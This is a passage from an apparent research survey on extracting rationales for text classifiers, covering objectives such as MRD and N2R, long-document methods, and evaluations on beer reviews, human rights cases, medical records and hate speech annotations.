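The mutual information criterion also favors misleading cues that were already in the data before any selector was trained. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Invariant Rationalization* that several parts of a text may be highly correlated with the label when only one is a plausible explanation. In beer reviews, for example, a good brand tends to make beer that both looks and tastes good. Praise for the taste therefore helps predict the appearance rating, even though the annotators based that rating on the review's comments on appearance.

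One can tell the two problems apart by counting how often a feature occurs in the full texts of each class, without a selector. If praise for taste is more common in reviews with good appearance ratings, the correlation is in the data. If full stops are equally common in both classes but the selector picks them mostly in one, the selector created the correlation. Filtering the dataset can reduce correlations in the data but not those the selector creates. The 2025 attacker experiments used beer reviews from which Lei and colleagues had already removed much of the correlation between aspects.

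Several methods keep the usual objective and add a penalty for certain cues. *Invariant Rationalization*, for example, penalises cues whose relation to the label changes between subsets of the data. Liu and colleagues object that developers need prior knowledge to choose suitable subsets. The weight of the penalty is also hard to set. If it is too small, taste words still score better than irrelevant words, and if it is too large, the objective barely separates real evidence from noise.

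### Replacing mutual information

*Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* proposes judging a rationale by what remains after its removal. MMI stands for maximum mutual information. The new objective, maximum remaining discrepancy (MRD), trains the selector to maximise:

KL( P(Y | full text) ‖ P(Y | text without the rationale) )

KL measures how far apart the predictions are before and after text is removed. Suppose "positive" has a probability of 0.95 given the full review. Removing a full stop leaves it at 0.95, and so does removing the praise for taste, because the description of the appearance still determines the label. Both removals score 0, so the praise counts no more than the full stop, whereas mutual information would reward it. Removing the description of the appearance might lower the probability to 0.70, which scores 0.20.

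MRD's training objective is close to comprehensiveness, so repeated evidence weakens it too. Its predictor trains on the full text and on the text without the rationale, never on the rationale alone. This removes the usual way for the selector to pass a code to the predictor, but it also loses the main guarantee of select-then-predict models, that the prediction depends only on the rationale.

With five seeds, MRD had a higher token F1 than every competing method in 17 of 18 tests with recurrent networks on beer and hotel reviews. The largest gain over the best competitor was 10.4 points, on beer palate, but the median gain was under two points.

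The 2025 paper *Breaking Free from MMI* examines a different problem, which is that a selector gains little by adding evidence once it has enough to predict the label. In "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much", for example, either half is enough to predict a positive label. To measure this effect, Liu and colleagues took the words that people had marked as evidence in beer reviews and replaced some of them with random words from the same review. Once about 60% of the rationale consisted of marked words, further marked words improved the prediction only slowly.

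Their method, N2R, trains the selector to maximise the norm of the rationale's representation, which is the length of the list of numbers when treated as a vector. It relies on earlier findings that a network produces larger norms for input it has learned to use. The predictor trains on the rationale as before. In this table of token F1 scores, each figure is a mean over five seeds:

| Dataset | Mutual information | Norm (N2R) | Both |
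|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 66.5 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Beer aroma | 65.8 | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| Hotel service | 46.8 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 35.6 | 39.8 | 40.4 |

The combination did best on all four datasets, so mutual information is still useful, probably early in training, when it gives the selector a stronger signal. The norm alone may not protect against degeneration. Full stops could also produce a large norm if the predictor has already learned to use them, and Liu and colleagues did not test N2R on a model that starts with such a code.

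Some recent methods abandon the old objective, but Dai and Goebel's model keeps it and relies on its teacher for guidance. The classifier in Brinner and Zarrieß's RTP cannot learn a code because it does not train on the selections.

### What beer and hotel reviews leave untested

Nearly all of these comparisons use token F1, which measures plausibility. Liu's group says its papers aim to explain the connection between a text and its label in the dataset, not the output of a particular model. A higher score is good evidence that the selector has found relevant words instead of punctuation, but it doesn't show how the selector chose them.

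The test data are also narrow. In the attacker study's beer datasets, the reviews with human rationales are almost all positive: 923 positive and 13 negative for appearance, 848 and 29 for aroma, and 785 and 20 for palate. A selector could fail on every negative review with little effect on its average score. The hotel test sets are balanced but contain only about 200 reviews each.

A two-valued label is especially easy to encode, because one token can signal it by being present or absent. When Yu and colleagues trained the basic model to predict beer ratings on a continuous scale, 90.1% of the selected words matched the human evidence, compared with 86.1% when it predicted one of two labels. They expected to see little degeneration in a task with 19 labels for the relation between two things named in a sentence, but they still found "quite a few cases". In one, the model labelled the relation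 in a sentence about viruses causing infections without selecting the word "infections".

Yu and colleagues also tried matching related questions from a technical help forum. The complement predictor raised the retrieval score from 43.6 to 48.6, but the unselected words alone still scored 46.1. They attribute this partly to each question containing more informative words than the rationale could hold.

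The largest gap in these experiments is text length. The beer and hotel reviews average about 125 to 155 tokens, and the attacker study cut every text at 256. People marked between 8.5% and 18.5% of each annotated review on average, or roughly 13 to 23 tokens. ERASER's clinical-trial articles are more than 30 times as long as the reviews, so a selector has far more irrelevant tokens it could use to encode the label. These articles also repeat their findings, which would weaken both the complement predictor's penalty and MRD's signal unless the selector found most of the repetitions. None of these experiments varied text length while keeping the task fixed, so they cannot show whether degeneration becomes more common in longer documents.

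## Studies of long documents

The beer and hotel reviews in most training experiments are shorter than a page. A discharge summary, a court judgment or an article on a clinical trial can be thousands of words long, and length affects both the classifier and the methods used to explain it.

### What changes with length

In a standard network like BERT, every token attends to every other token. Each time the network calculates attention, a 512-token text needs 262,144 weights and a 4,096-token text needs 16.8 million, 64 times as many. Developers therefore commonly limited such networks to 512 tokens. Longformer, a network for longer texts, saves computation by letting most tokens attend only to nearby ones.

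One token's attention weights over a text add up to 1, so the average weight is 0.06 in a 16-token sentence pair but only 0.0002 in a 4,761-token article. A few words in the article may still have much higher weights than the rest, but most of the ranking depends on tiny differences between thousands of weights near zero.

Erasure, which deletes each word in turn, takes 20 runs of the classifier for a 20-word sentence and 2,000 runs for a 2,000-word report. Each run on the report also processes 100 times as much text, so the total work is at least 10,000 times greater.

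A label also provides less information per token in a long text. "Positive" or "negative" provides at most one bit, whether the text has 17 words or 1,700. As a result, a long text has many more selections of words that fit the training labels equally well.

The evidence may be sparse, repeated or both, as in ERASER's clinical-trial articles. Repetition makes evidence easier to find, but makes it harder to confirm a correct rationale by erasing it.

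### How repetition lowers the score of a correct rationale

Take a text of two sentences: "The drug lowered blood pressure. In conclusion, blood pressure fell." Suppose a classifier gives the label "lowered" a probability of 0.95 when it reads either sentence or both, and 0.35 when it reads neither. A method returns the first sentence as the rationale:

sufficiency = 0.95 − 0.95 = 0

comprehensiveness = 0.95 − 0.95 = 0

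The rationale is correct because the classifier does respond to that sentence, but its comprehensiveness is no better than that of an irrelevant sentence. Returning both sentences would raise comprehensiveness to 0.60, though a short rationale may not have room for every statement of a finding that an article states five times. Methods that score text by deleting one piece at a time have a related problem, since neither sentence appears to matter when the other remains.

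Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, compare this to a firing squad. If two soldiers shoot a prisoner, stopping only one would not save him, so testing one soldier at a time makes both look innocent.

Edin and colleagues found that when one attention score is removed inside a language model, another position carrying the same value can take over its weight and leave the output unchanged. They call this attention self-repair. Suppose two positions each have an attention weight of 0.5 and carry the value 1, and a third has a weight near 0 and carries the value 0. Removing the first position's score shifts its weight to the second, so the output stays at 1. The output changes only if both scores are removed. Edin and colleagues found cases of self-repair in every text they examined. They also prove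 that the gradient for such a score is close to zero, so gradient methods, like removing scores one at a time, can miss repeated evidence.

### An accurate classifier with nearly random rationales

In *Finding the Needle in a Haystack*, Bujel, Caines and colleagues (2023) trained long-text classifiers on labels alone and compared the words the classifiers ranked highest with the words people had marked as evidence. The film reviews in the study averaged 686 words, and 73% were longer than 512 words. People had marked about 8% of the words.

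The baseline was Longformer's own attention, taken from the special token that represents the whole text. The alternatives added a separate layer, called soft attention, to score tokens.

In *weighted* soft attention, this layer gives each token i a score s between 0 and 1 and combines the token representations t in proportion to those scores:

document representation = Σ wᵢtᵢ, where wᵢ = sᵢ^β / Σ sⱼ^β

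The number β controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. The classifier predicts the label from this combined representation. Two further losses push the lowest score in each text towards 0 and the highest towards the label, which is 1 or 0.

The method works for single sentences. In a long review, however, only two tokens receive the direct signal in each pass through the training data. Over 20 passes, that is at most 40 tokens, or 6% of an average review. Bujel and colleagues found that about 5% of tokens received the signal during training. Most token scores stayed close to 1, so the method selected nearly every token.

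*Ranked* soft attention gives every token a direct signal. It sorts the tokens by score, pushes the top k% towards the document's label and pushes the rest towards 0:

ranking loss = average of (s − label)² over the top k% + average of s² over the rest

With k at 8%, an average positive review has about 55 words pushed up and 631 pushed down.

*Compositional* soft attention keeps this loss but replaces Longformer with RoBERTa, which encodes each sentence separately. The scoring layer then combines the tokens from all the sentences. These are the results for the evidence in positive reviews, in per cent:

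| Method | Label F1 | Token F1 | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | – | 5.46 | 8.46 |
| Longformer, own attention | 94.42 | 5.90 | 7.85 |
| Longformer, weighted soft attention | 93.41 | 6.89 | 7.81 |
| Longformer, ranked soft attention | 92.63 | 14.13 | 11.97 |
| RoBERTa, compositional soft attention | 91.85 | 25.46 | 26.82 |

The models rank in opposite orders on label accuracy and token F1. Longformer with its own attention classified best, but its rationales were practically no better than random ones. The compositional model classified worst and had by far the best rationales. On the evidence in negative reviews, this Longformer again had the best label score, 94.60, with a token F1 of 5.71, and the compositional model again had the worst, 90.82, with a token F1 of 27.27.

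Part of the gap in token F1 may come from the evaluation. Half of the reviews in this test were negative, and no word in them counted as evidence for a positive label. A method that selects a fixed share of every text is therefore wrong about every word it selects in those reviews, while soft attention can avoid selecting any. Random selection and Longformer's attention are both penalized in this way, so the comparison between those two is fair. The compositional model also scores far higher on mean average precision, which measures the quality of the ranking without a cut-off.

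A likely reason is that Longformer mixes information across the whole review, whereas RoBERTa can mix it only within a sentence. This would also explain the lower label accuracy, because some sentences are hard to interpret without the others.

The compositional model had no such advantage on two sets of essays by learners of English, which averaged 213 and 441 words and where the evidence was grammatical errors. The model's token F1 was 20.4 and 21.1, compared with 19.1 and 22.2 for Longformer with ranked soft attention. The shorter texts or the different task may explain this result.

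Bujel and colleagues measured plausibility but did not test faithfulness by erasing text to see whether the predictions changed. Longformer may have relied on words that people had not marked, in which case its attention could be faithful and still score at chance. The compositional model's rationales agree better with people's, but the study cannot show whether they also describe the model's decisions better.

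### Ways to fit a long text into a classifier

The way a classifier handles length limits which rationales a method can extract from it.

| Design | What it can extract | What it cannot extract |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Words or sentences from the part it keeps | Anything after the cut |
| Chunks with a hierarchical encoder | Chunks, if the model weights them | Words within a chunk, without a further method |
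| Sentence selection before classification | Whole sentences from anywhere | Sentences the selector missed, or single words |
| Paragraph selection during training | Whole paragraphs from anywhere | The sentence within a paragraph that mattered |

Truncation does little harm if the limit is generous. Liu and colleagues tested their N2R method on film reviews averaging 774 words, cut at 1,024, and it still outperformed methods based on mutual information. Truncating hospital records is riskier. In *The Anatomy of Evidence*, Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025) examined where professional coders had marked evidence for diagnoses in records averaging about 2,000 words. Coders who marked just enough evidence found most of it near the beginning and end of discharge summaries, so a model that reads only the first 512 tokens would miss the evidence near the end.

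A hierarchical encoder processes each chunk of a document separately and then combines the results. If it combines them with attention, the weights can be used to rank the chunks. *EpiLens* (2026) includes a hierarchical baseline for scientific papers that uses averaging instead. The baseline encodes windows of up to 8,192 tokens with ModernBERT, a newer long-text encoder, then averages the token representations within each window and averages the windows. Every window counts equally, so finding the influential passage would require a separate scoring method. Cadigan and colleagues write that hierarchical models built on BERT can need a prohibitive amount of memory.

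Choosing sentences first avoids much of that computation. *Improving the Efficiency of Long Document Classification using Sentence Ranking Approach* (2025) scores each sentence by adding up the TF-IDF values of its words. TF is a word's share of the sentence, and IDF is higher for words that occur in fewer of the article's sentences, so the score is roughly the average rarity of the sentence's words. In an article of 50 sentences, the usual logarithmic formula gives an IDF of 3.9 to a word that occurs in one sentence and 0.7 to a word that occurs in 25.

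This selector does not use the label, so its choices cannot reveal the label to the classifier. But it cannot distinguish the rare words that matter for the task from those that don't, and it gives little weight to a finding that the article repeats. The approach still works reasonably well for classification. In *Efficient Zero-Shot Long Document Classification by Reducing Context Through Sentence Ranking* (2025), a classifier trained on short headlines was more accurate on the top-ranked sentences of long articles than on the first, last or random ones. This shows that the sentences helped the classifier, but not that people would choose them as reasons.

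A trained selector can adapt to the task. Cadigan and colleagues describe CogLTX, which uses one BERT model to choose passages and another to predict from them. Training the selector again makes it possible for its choice of passages to become a code that conveys the label to the predictor.

### Selecting paragraphs in human rights cases

In *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021) trained a selector and predictor on 9,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and tested them on another 1,000. The model takes the facts of a case as input, predicts which of 40 articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the applicant claims the state violated, and selects the paragraphs that support this prediction. Paragraphs are a suitable unit for selection in these texts because each one describes a self-contained fact.

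A small version of BERT encodes each paragraph separately, and two further layers combine information across paragraphs. The selector then scores each paragraph between 0 and 1 and keeps those that score above 0.5, and the predictor uses the representations of the kept paragraphs. On one 32-gigabyte graphics processor, the model could process up to 50 paragraphs of 256 words, or 12,800 words.

The training objective adds penalties, or regularisers, to the prediction loss. The one for length is:

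sparsity loss = |0.3 − share of paragraphs selected|

In a case with 20 paragraphs, selecting six incurs no penalty and selecting ten incurs a penalty of 0.2. The 30% target came from the share of paragraphs that the court cited in its decisions. Chalkidis and colleagues also tried the usual penalty for scattered selections, but it did not help. The relevant facts of a case may be pages apart.

Chalkidis and colleagues also adapted Yu and colleagues' complement predictor, which penalises a selection that predicts no better than the unselected text. Because a selection can pass this test and still omit important facts, they introduced a singularity loss, which compares the selection with a new random one each time. The loss has more weight when the two selections overlap less. For two selections of six paragraphs each, the weight is 1 if they share none, 0.5 if they share three and 0 if they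 are identical.

The best model used the sparsity and singularity losses:

| Input | Micro-F1 | Change in probability of the correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| All paragraphs | 72.8 | – |
| Selected paragraphs only | 70.5 | 0.040 (sufficiency) |
| Unselected paragraphs only | 55.9 | 0.204 (comprehensiveness) |

A model without paragraph selection scored 73.7, so selecting paragraphs reduced accuracy only slightly. But the unselected paragraphs still gave a score of 55.9, compared with 30.8 for a random classifier. They may contain further evidence for the same claims. They may also carry information from the selected paragraphs, because the model mixes the paragraphs before selecting any. Chalkidis and colleagues acknowledge this leak, which also weakens the guarantee that the predictor used only the selected text.

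A lawyer with experience of the court marked the relevant paragraphs in 50 cases. For each case, the evaluators compared these with the same number of the model's top paragraphs, and on average 53.6% matched. Random selection reached 35.1%. The version without the singularity loss reached 51.9%, but its results varied more between runs (a standard deviation of 5.7 points, compared with 2.3). The singularity loss may therefore have improved stability more than average quality.

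The errors were often systematic. The model tended to select references to health problems and medical examinations as support for a claim of torture, even when the case contained no concrete evidence of torture. It also made one selection for the whole case, so if it predicted two violations, a reader could not tell which paragraph supported which. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) also studies cases from this court, but uses methods that extract passages instead of whole paragraphs.

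### Sentence extraction from death investigation reports

Gupta, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied sentence selection to forensic texts in *Evidence-Anchored Overdose Death Prediction from Death Investigation Reports*. Official confirmation of an overdose can take months, but investigators write a report within days. The researchers used 9,263 of these reports to predict whether each death was an overdose.

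One pipeline first uses Clinical-ModernBERT, a medical version of ModernBERT, to check every sentence for 18 expert-defined features, such as a prior overdose or powder at the scene. A language model with eight billion parameters then predicts the label. No human-marked sentences were available to train Clinical-ModernBERT, so its training labels came from a majority vote of three larger language models. Agreement among the three was modest, with a kappa of 0.36.

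The table gives macro-F1 for two choices of the second model.

| Input to the second model | Llama-3.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 0.811 | 0.766 |
| Extracted sentences | 0.778 | 0.765 |
| Report and standard statements of the features | 0.812 | 0.776 |
| Report and extracted sentences | 0.829 | 0.831 |

A rule-based system already in use, which relies on expert annotations, scored 0.721. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the extracted sentences are not sufficient on their own. This conclusion holds for Llama-3.1, but Qwen3 did about as well with the extracted sentences as with the whole report.

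Adding the extracted sentences helped even though the report already contained them. Qwen3 may have overlooked some of this evidence in the full text. The extractor had also learned from the larger models' labels for individual sentences, so it could provide guidance that a single label per report does not.

The best version does not guarantee faithfulness, because the second model still reads the full report and may ignore the extracted sentences. In one case, the extractor correctly found a cut straw, a loose pill and crushed powder, but the model predicted that the death was not an overdose. The researchers think the model gave too much weight to the family's denial of drug use. A reader shown only the physical evidence would see accurate quotations that do not explain the prediction. The study did not test the model on reports with the extracted sentences removed.

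The design lets experts correct the evidence before the model makes a prediction. Experts edited 204 samples, and in 111 of them the extractor had selected too much, for example by treating a drug found at the scene as proof of past use. The extractor's F1 rose from 0.602 to 0.684 after it was trained with this feedback.

### Attention and repeated evidence in hospital records

Medical coding assigns standard codes for diagnoses and procedures to a patient's record. One record may need 15 codes, each with its own evidence. In *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* (2024), Edin, Borgholt and colleagues tested token-scoring methods on the PLM-ICD network, using discharge summaries in which coders had marked the evidence.

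Attention often ranked punctuation and other tokens without letters or digits among the most important. Such tokens made up 32% of all tokens but only 6% of those in the marked evidence. Across ten versions of the same model trained from different random starting points, those whose attention favoured such tokens more tended to have less plausible and less comprehensive rationales, with correlations of about −0.89 and −0.86.

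Edin and colleagues suspect that the network stores information from the surrounding text at tokens without letters or digits. The training loss doesn't determine where this information is stored, so the location can change from one run to the next. They multiplied attention by a gradient-based score, which raised token F1 from 36.6% to 41.5% and made the rationales more faithful. Using attention alone but ignoring the tokens without letters or digits raised F1 to 40.2%, so these tokens account for much of attention's lower score.

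In *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) measured faithfulness by the loss of coding precision. When PLM-ICD was given only the 200 tokens it attended to most, 11–16% of the text, precision fell by 10% for the 50 most common codes and by 25% for the full set of codes. Removing the most-attended tokens had a smaller effect on PLM-ICD than on an older network. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to PLM-ICD's pre-training, which helps it use the remaining text, but repeated evidence in the text would produce the same pattern.

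In this study, PLM-ICD's attention had a token F1 of only 4.3% against human evidence, compared with Edin and colleagues' 36.6%. Rationale length probably explains much of the difference. Medical professionals marked an average of about 13 tokens per code, so a 200-token rationale that included all 13 would still have an F1 of 12%. Edin and colleagues instead chose a cut-off that worked well on separate validation records.

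Incomplete marking also lowers these scores. The coders in the older dataset may have marked only the first of several mentions of a disease. Beckh and colleagues found that the best model included at least one correct token in roughly 80% of cases. In about half of the remaining cases, they judged that the model had selected words with the same meaning as the marked evidence, such as "obese" for "obesity". Two authors with basic medical knowledge made these judgements without seeing the context, so the share is a rough estimate.

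### Faithfulness tests on newer models

Edin, Christensen and colleagues also developed gradient interaction modifications (GIM), a scoring method designed to correct for self-repair. During the backward pass, GIM spreads the attention weights more evenly, so that the gradient reflects what would happen if several scores changed together. It also corrects for two other interactions inside the network. They tested it on seven language models, with tasks that included film reviews and yes/no questions. On film reviews with the eight-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, GIM had a comprehensiveness of 0.71, compared with 0.41 for integrated gradients, and a sufficiency (lower is better) of 0.48, compared with 0.52.

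The gain is weak evidence that self-repair was the main problem. Removing the correction for self-repair lowered comprehensiveness on film reviews by at most 0.05 in the five models tested, while removing one of the other corrections lowered it by up to 0.46. The researchers did not report results by text length, and they left out erasure-based methods because these took too much computation.

Comparable tests are harder to find for encoders designed for long texts. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) includes ModernBERT in a study of faithfulness, but uses short texts such as sentences from film reviews. Kamp and colleagues also used ModernBERT, but with artificial texts of only 20 tokens. *EpiLens* runs ModernBERT on whole scientific papers, but only as a classification baseline. Gupta and colleagues use its medical version to extract sentences, but do not run an erasure test.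 None of these four studies measures the faithfulness of ModernBERT's rationales on texts near its limit of 8,192 tokens.

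## Comparisons with the reasons that people give

A machine's rationale can differ from a human-marked one for three reasons. The classifier may have relied on poor evidence, the extraction method may have misidentified what the classifier relied on, or people may have left unmarked other text that supports the label just as well. Token F1 and similar scores fall in all three cases, so distinguishing between them requires other evidence.

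### A corrected set of human rights cases

*Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* tests rationales on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The classifier predicts whether the court found a violation of the applicant's rights.

The researchers first had to correct the labels. Earlier datasets labelled many cases as non-violations because their conclusions lacked keywords such as "violation". Most of these cases were inadmissible, meaning that the court had never decided whether anyone's rights were violated. In a dataset from 2019, only 1,143 of the 5,263 cases labelled as non-violations were genuine, compared with 1,005 of 1,045 in the dataset that Chalkidis and colleagues published in 2021.

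The researchers used filters designed by a legal expert to collect 15,221 cases with a violation and 1,573 without. Their experiments used all the cases without a violation and an equal number with one. They report an average of 4,300 tokens per case in this balanced set, but their total of 9.4 million tokens for 3,146 cases implies about 3,000.

The classifier was LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT pre-trained on legal text. It processes each case in chunks of up to 512 tokens, and an additional attention layer combines the chunks. Its F1 score was 0.77, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Two networks built for longer inputs, Legal-Longformer and ModernBERT, did worse.

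The researchers extracted rationales with MaRC, which learns a mask for each text, and with instance-specific selection, which chooses among candidate rationales from several scoring methods. They adapted instance-specific selection to legal texts by making it return many contiguous fragments of at least five tokens instead of a single rationale.

### Faithfulness scores that disagree

The first two rows of the table give the normalised scores. The other two give the classifier's F1 on the rationale alone and on the case with the rationale removed.

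| Score | Random | LIME | Attention | Scaled attention | Instance-specific selection | MaRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised sufficiency (higher is better) | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Normalised comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| F1 on the rationale only (higher is better) | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| F1 without the rationale (lower is better) | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.44 |

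MaRC has by far the best normalised scores, which is partly expected because it searches for masks that do well on both tests. Its rationales were shorter than those from instance-specific selection, averaging about 520 tokens per case compared with 570, so its higher scores did not come from selecting more text.

The F1 scores are much less favourable to MaRC. F1 on its rationales alone was 0.58, not far above the 0.51 for random text and well below the 0.77 it would have reached if the rationales had preserved all of the classifier's predictions. Attention reached 0.73, even though its normalised sufficiency was close to random. The researchers point out that the two measures can diverge because F1 depends only on the predicted label, while the normalised scores depend on the classifier's confidence. Removing random text lowered F1 from 0.77 to 0.54, about as much as removing the fragments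 chosen by instance-specific selection did. The classifier seems to perform worse when any text is missing, which makes all of the removal scores harder to interpret.

The researchers also ran ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test, to compare the methods at equal length. This reversed the order of the two main methods, putting instance-specific selection ahead of MaRC, and plain attention did better than both. They suggest that MaRC and instance-specific selection depend on whole spans, whereas ROAR gives higher scores to methods that rank single tokens well.

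### What a lawyer made of the rationales

In the main evaluation, one legal expert (Expert A) read the facts of ten cases in which the court had found a violation, five concerning the right to a fair trial (Article 6) and five concerning private and family life (Article 8). Expert A knew the outcome and marked the text that supported it. A second legal expert (Expert B) then read 30 sets of fragments, three for each case, selected by MaRC, instance-specific selection and Expert A. Without seeing the rest of the case, Expert B judged whether each set supported the finding of a violation and whether it was sufficient to infer one.

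MaRC's rationales failed both tests in seven of the ten cases, and those from instance-specific selection failed both in nine. Expert B complained mainly that the text was incomprehensible. Some fragments had no subject ("stated that, based"), and others cut across a paragraph break ("000.8. on 28"). Expert B commented "Random words, rationales do not make any sense at all" on the instance-specific rationale for *Malayevy v. Russia*, a dispute over a flat in Moscow. That rationale consisted of 25 fragments, including "the city . 6 . on an" and "family . 12 . on 15".

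All 25 fragments in that case contain a full stop, and 14 contain a paragraph number. Attention also tended to favour punctuation in hospital records, and Edin and colleagues suspected that the network stored information about the surrounding text in the punctuation. If LEGAL-BERT does the same, its prediction could depend heavily on full stops that mean nothing to a lawyer.

MaRC's fragments were longer and sometimes came close to the human marks. In *Vassallo v. Hungary*, a case about two children whose mother had taken them from Spain, Expert A marked the sentence in which the other parent applied for "the return of the children to Spain". MaRC selected part of the same sentence but stopped at "the return of".

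Expert A marked whole paragraphs or long unbroken passages as rationales. Over the ten cases, Expert A marked 91 passages totaling 3,959 tokens, an average of 44 each, while MaRC selected 168 fragments totaling 5,183 tokens, an average of 31 each. Expert A's rationales also kept the events in order, which matters in fair-trial cases because the violation may lie in how the proceedings unfolded.

### How much ten cases and one evaluator can show

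The sample is too small to rank the two methods. Seven failures in ten are compatible with a true failure rate from 35% to 93%, and nine in ten with a rate from 55% to almost 100%. Both intervals suggest that failures are common. The researchers attribute the small sample to cost, since the expert annotation alone came to thousands of euros.

The ten cases may also be unusual. Instance-specific selection produced about 11 fragments per case in this sample, compared with 45 in the whole test set. All ten cases involved a violation, so the comparison did not test rationales for non-violations. The paper does not report how the classifier labelled these cases. MaRC explains the predicted label, so if the classifier wrongly predicted "no violation" for some of them, MaRC's rationales for those cases would have been evidence that there was no violation.

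Only Expert B evaluated the final rationales, and another lawyer might have been more lenient. The best check on Expert B's strictness would be the pass rate for Expert A's marks. The paper describes these marks as far more sufficient but doesn't report how many passed.

Expert B was not alone in having a low opinion of such fragments. At an earlier stage of the project, several legal experts judged single fragments from five other cases. By majority vote, they found that 13 of MaRC's 159 fragments and 8 of the 170 from instance-specific selection supported the outcome. Agreement among the experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.73 for MaRC and 0.53 for instance-specific selection. The researchers later dropped this test because a single fragment conveys little, even when the whole set is informative.

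### Language models as judges

Expert time is expensive, so the researchers tried to replace Expert B with a language model. They gave the same 30 sets of fragments to Llama-3.1 (70 billion parameters), Mixtral and Gemma 2, either with instructions alone or with Expert B's answers on four other cases as examples. They also tried a version with Expert B's comments reworded more formally.

Agreement with Expert B was weak. The highest Cohen's kappa was 0.40, for Llama on sufficiency without examples, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.71. The lowest was −0.23, for Gemma on support. In 16 of the 18 combinations of model, question and prompt, the interval reached zero or below, so the agreement could have been due to chance.

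The models and Expert B assessed support by somewhat different criteria. The models' prompt defined "support" as a connection between the facts and the article of the Convention, whereas Expert B judged whether the text supported the finding of a violation. Text about a family dispute could therefore count as support under the prompt's definition but not under Expert B's criterion.

The models often agreed with one another much more than with the expert. On the formal examples, Mixtral and Gemma had a kappa of 0.87 on sufficiency, but their kappas with Expert B were only 0.19 and 0.21. Agreement among model judges is therefore poor evidence that a lawyer would reach the same verdict. Current models are far more capable than these three and may do better, but the small sample would make an improvement hard to detect.

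### Which cause fits the court cases

The researchers conclude that the classifier lacks genuine legal grounds for its decisions, but poor extraction would explain their results at least as well as poor evidence. When a fragment stops before "the children", the method has ended it in the wrong place, whatever the classifier relied on. The two methods also rank differently for faithfulness depending on the score used, so neither set of fragments reliably shows what the classifier used.

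Extending each fragment to the full sentence and asking Expert B again would be an easy test for poor extraction. If Expert B found the full sentences convincing, the classifier might have been relying on sensible passages. If Expert B found them irrelevant, it would be more likely that the classifier relied on poor evidence, though the method might still have picked the wrong sentences.

Another useful test would be to give the classifier only Expert A's passages. If it made the same predictions, the passages would at least contain enough information for the classifier to predict the label, and the machine's fragments might be another set of text that supports the same label. The paper does not report faithfulness scores for the human rationales.

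### How human rationales score on faithfulness tests

Carton and colleagues ran this kind of test on six datasets and found that human rationales often scored poorly on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Their examples suggest different causes. Some annotators had left out evidence, such as the second of two insults. In the case of "sits" and "laying", the annotators had marked the right words, and the poor score was due to the classifier.

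A more general reason is that people mark evidence that supports the correct label, and they mark it for readers who share their knowledge of the world. The tests measure how the evidence affects one classifier, which may lack that knowledge or use a shortcut. A low score therefore does not show that the human rationale is a bad explanation of the label.

The same marks can also score differently with different classifiers. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* calculates sufficiency for human rationales on six datasets. When the input was only the rationale, BERT's confidence fell on average, while ModernBERT's tended to rise for the same rationales.

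Metzner and colleagues trained classifiers to identify, from pathology reports, which of 69 sites in the body a cancer had started in. They had 99,125 rationales, which specialists had marked while checking the output of an automatic coding system. The specialists marked evidence only when they disagreed with the system's diagnosis, so these reports were probably harder than average.

Metzner and colleagues trained three copies of Clinical-Longformer, a network that reads up to 4,096 tokens: one on full reports, one on reports without the marked text, and one on the marked text alone. They then tested all three on full reports. Accuracy was 88.5% after training on full reports, 88.1% without the marked text and 80.1% with the marked text alone. In a second version of the network, with extra attention layers for words and phrases, accuracy was 90.0% whether or not the training reports included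 the marked text.

Removing the marked text had only a small effect, which suggests that the reports contain other, unmarked evidence of the cancer site. The researchers had removed every exact repeat of a marked phrase, but the same finding could still appear in different words. Macro F1, which gives rare cancers as much weight as common ones, fell slightly more, from 0.567 to 0.553 in the standard version, so the marked text may matter more for rare sites.

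Metzner and colleagues take the poor result for marked text alone as a sign that classifiers need more of the report than people mark. But the classifier in that test was trained on phrases averaging 14 words and then had to classify reports averaging about 550 words. Much of the loss may come from this change in length. Also, about 17% of the marked phrases were only one or two words long, and for prostate cancer 50% were.

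### When annotators disagree about the reasons

If people mark different words, a rationale has no single human standard to match. *Disagreeing Rationales* examines this with two hate-speech datasets. HateXplain has 20,000 English posts from Twitter and Gab, and three people labelled each one as normal, offensive or hate speech. HateBRXplain has 7,000 Portuguese comments about Brazilian politicians, which two experts labelled as offensive or not.

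| Dataset | Agreement on labels (alpha) | Agreement on rationales (alpha) | Average overlap between annotators' rationales (IOU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| HateBRXplain | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

The average overlap between annotators in HateXplain is 0.35, below the 0.5 that ERASER requires before a predicted span counts as a match. Under a similar rule, one annotator's rationale would typically not count as a match for another's.

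In one English post attacking supporters of immigration, two annotators chose "hate speech" and the third chose "offensive". All three marked "immigration", "islamic", "progressives" and "globalists". Only the third marked "idiot", "culture" and "refugees". Of the three common ways to combine such marks, keeping only the words that everyone marked leaves four, majority vote leaves six, and keeping every word that anyone marked leaves nine. Majority vote drops "idiot", which may be why the third annotator considered the post offensive rather than hateful. A classifier that highlighted "idiot" would then lose points even though a person had given the same reason.

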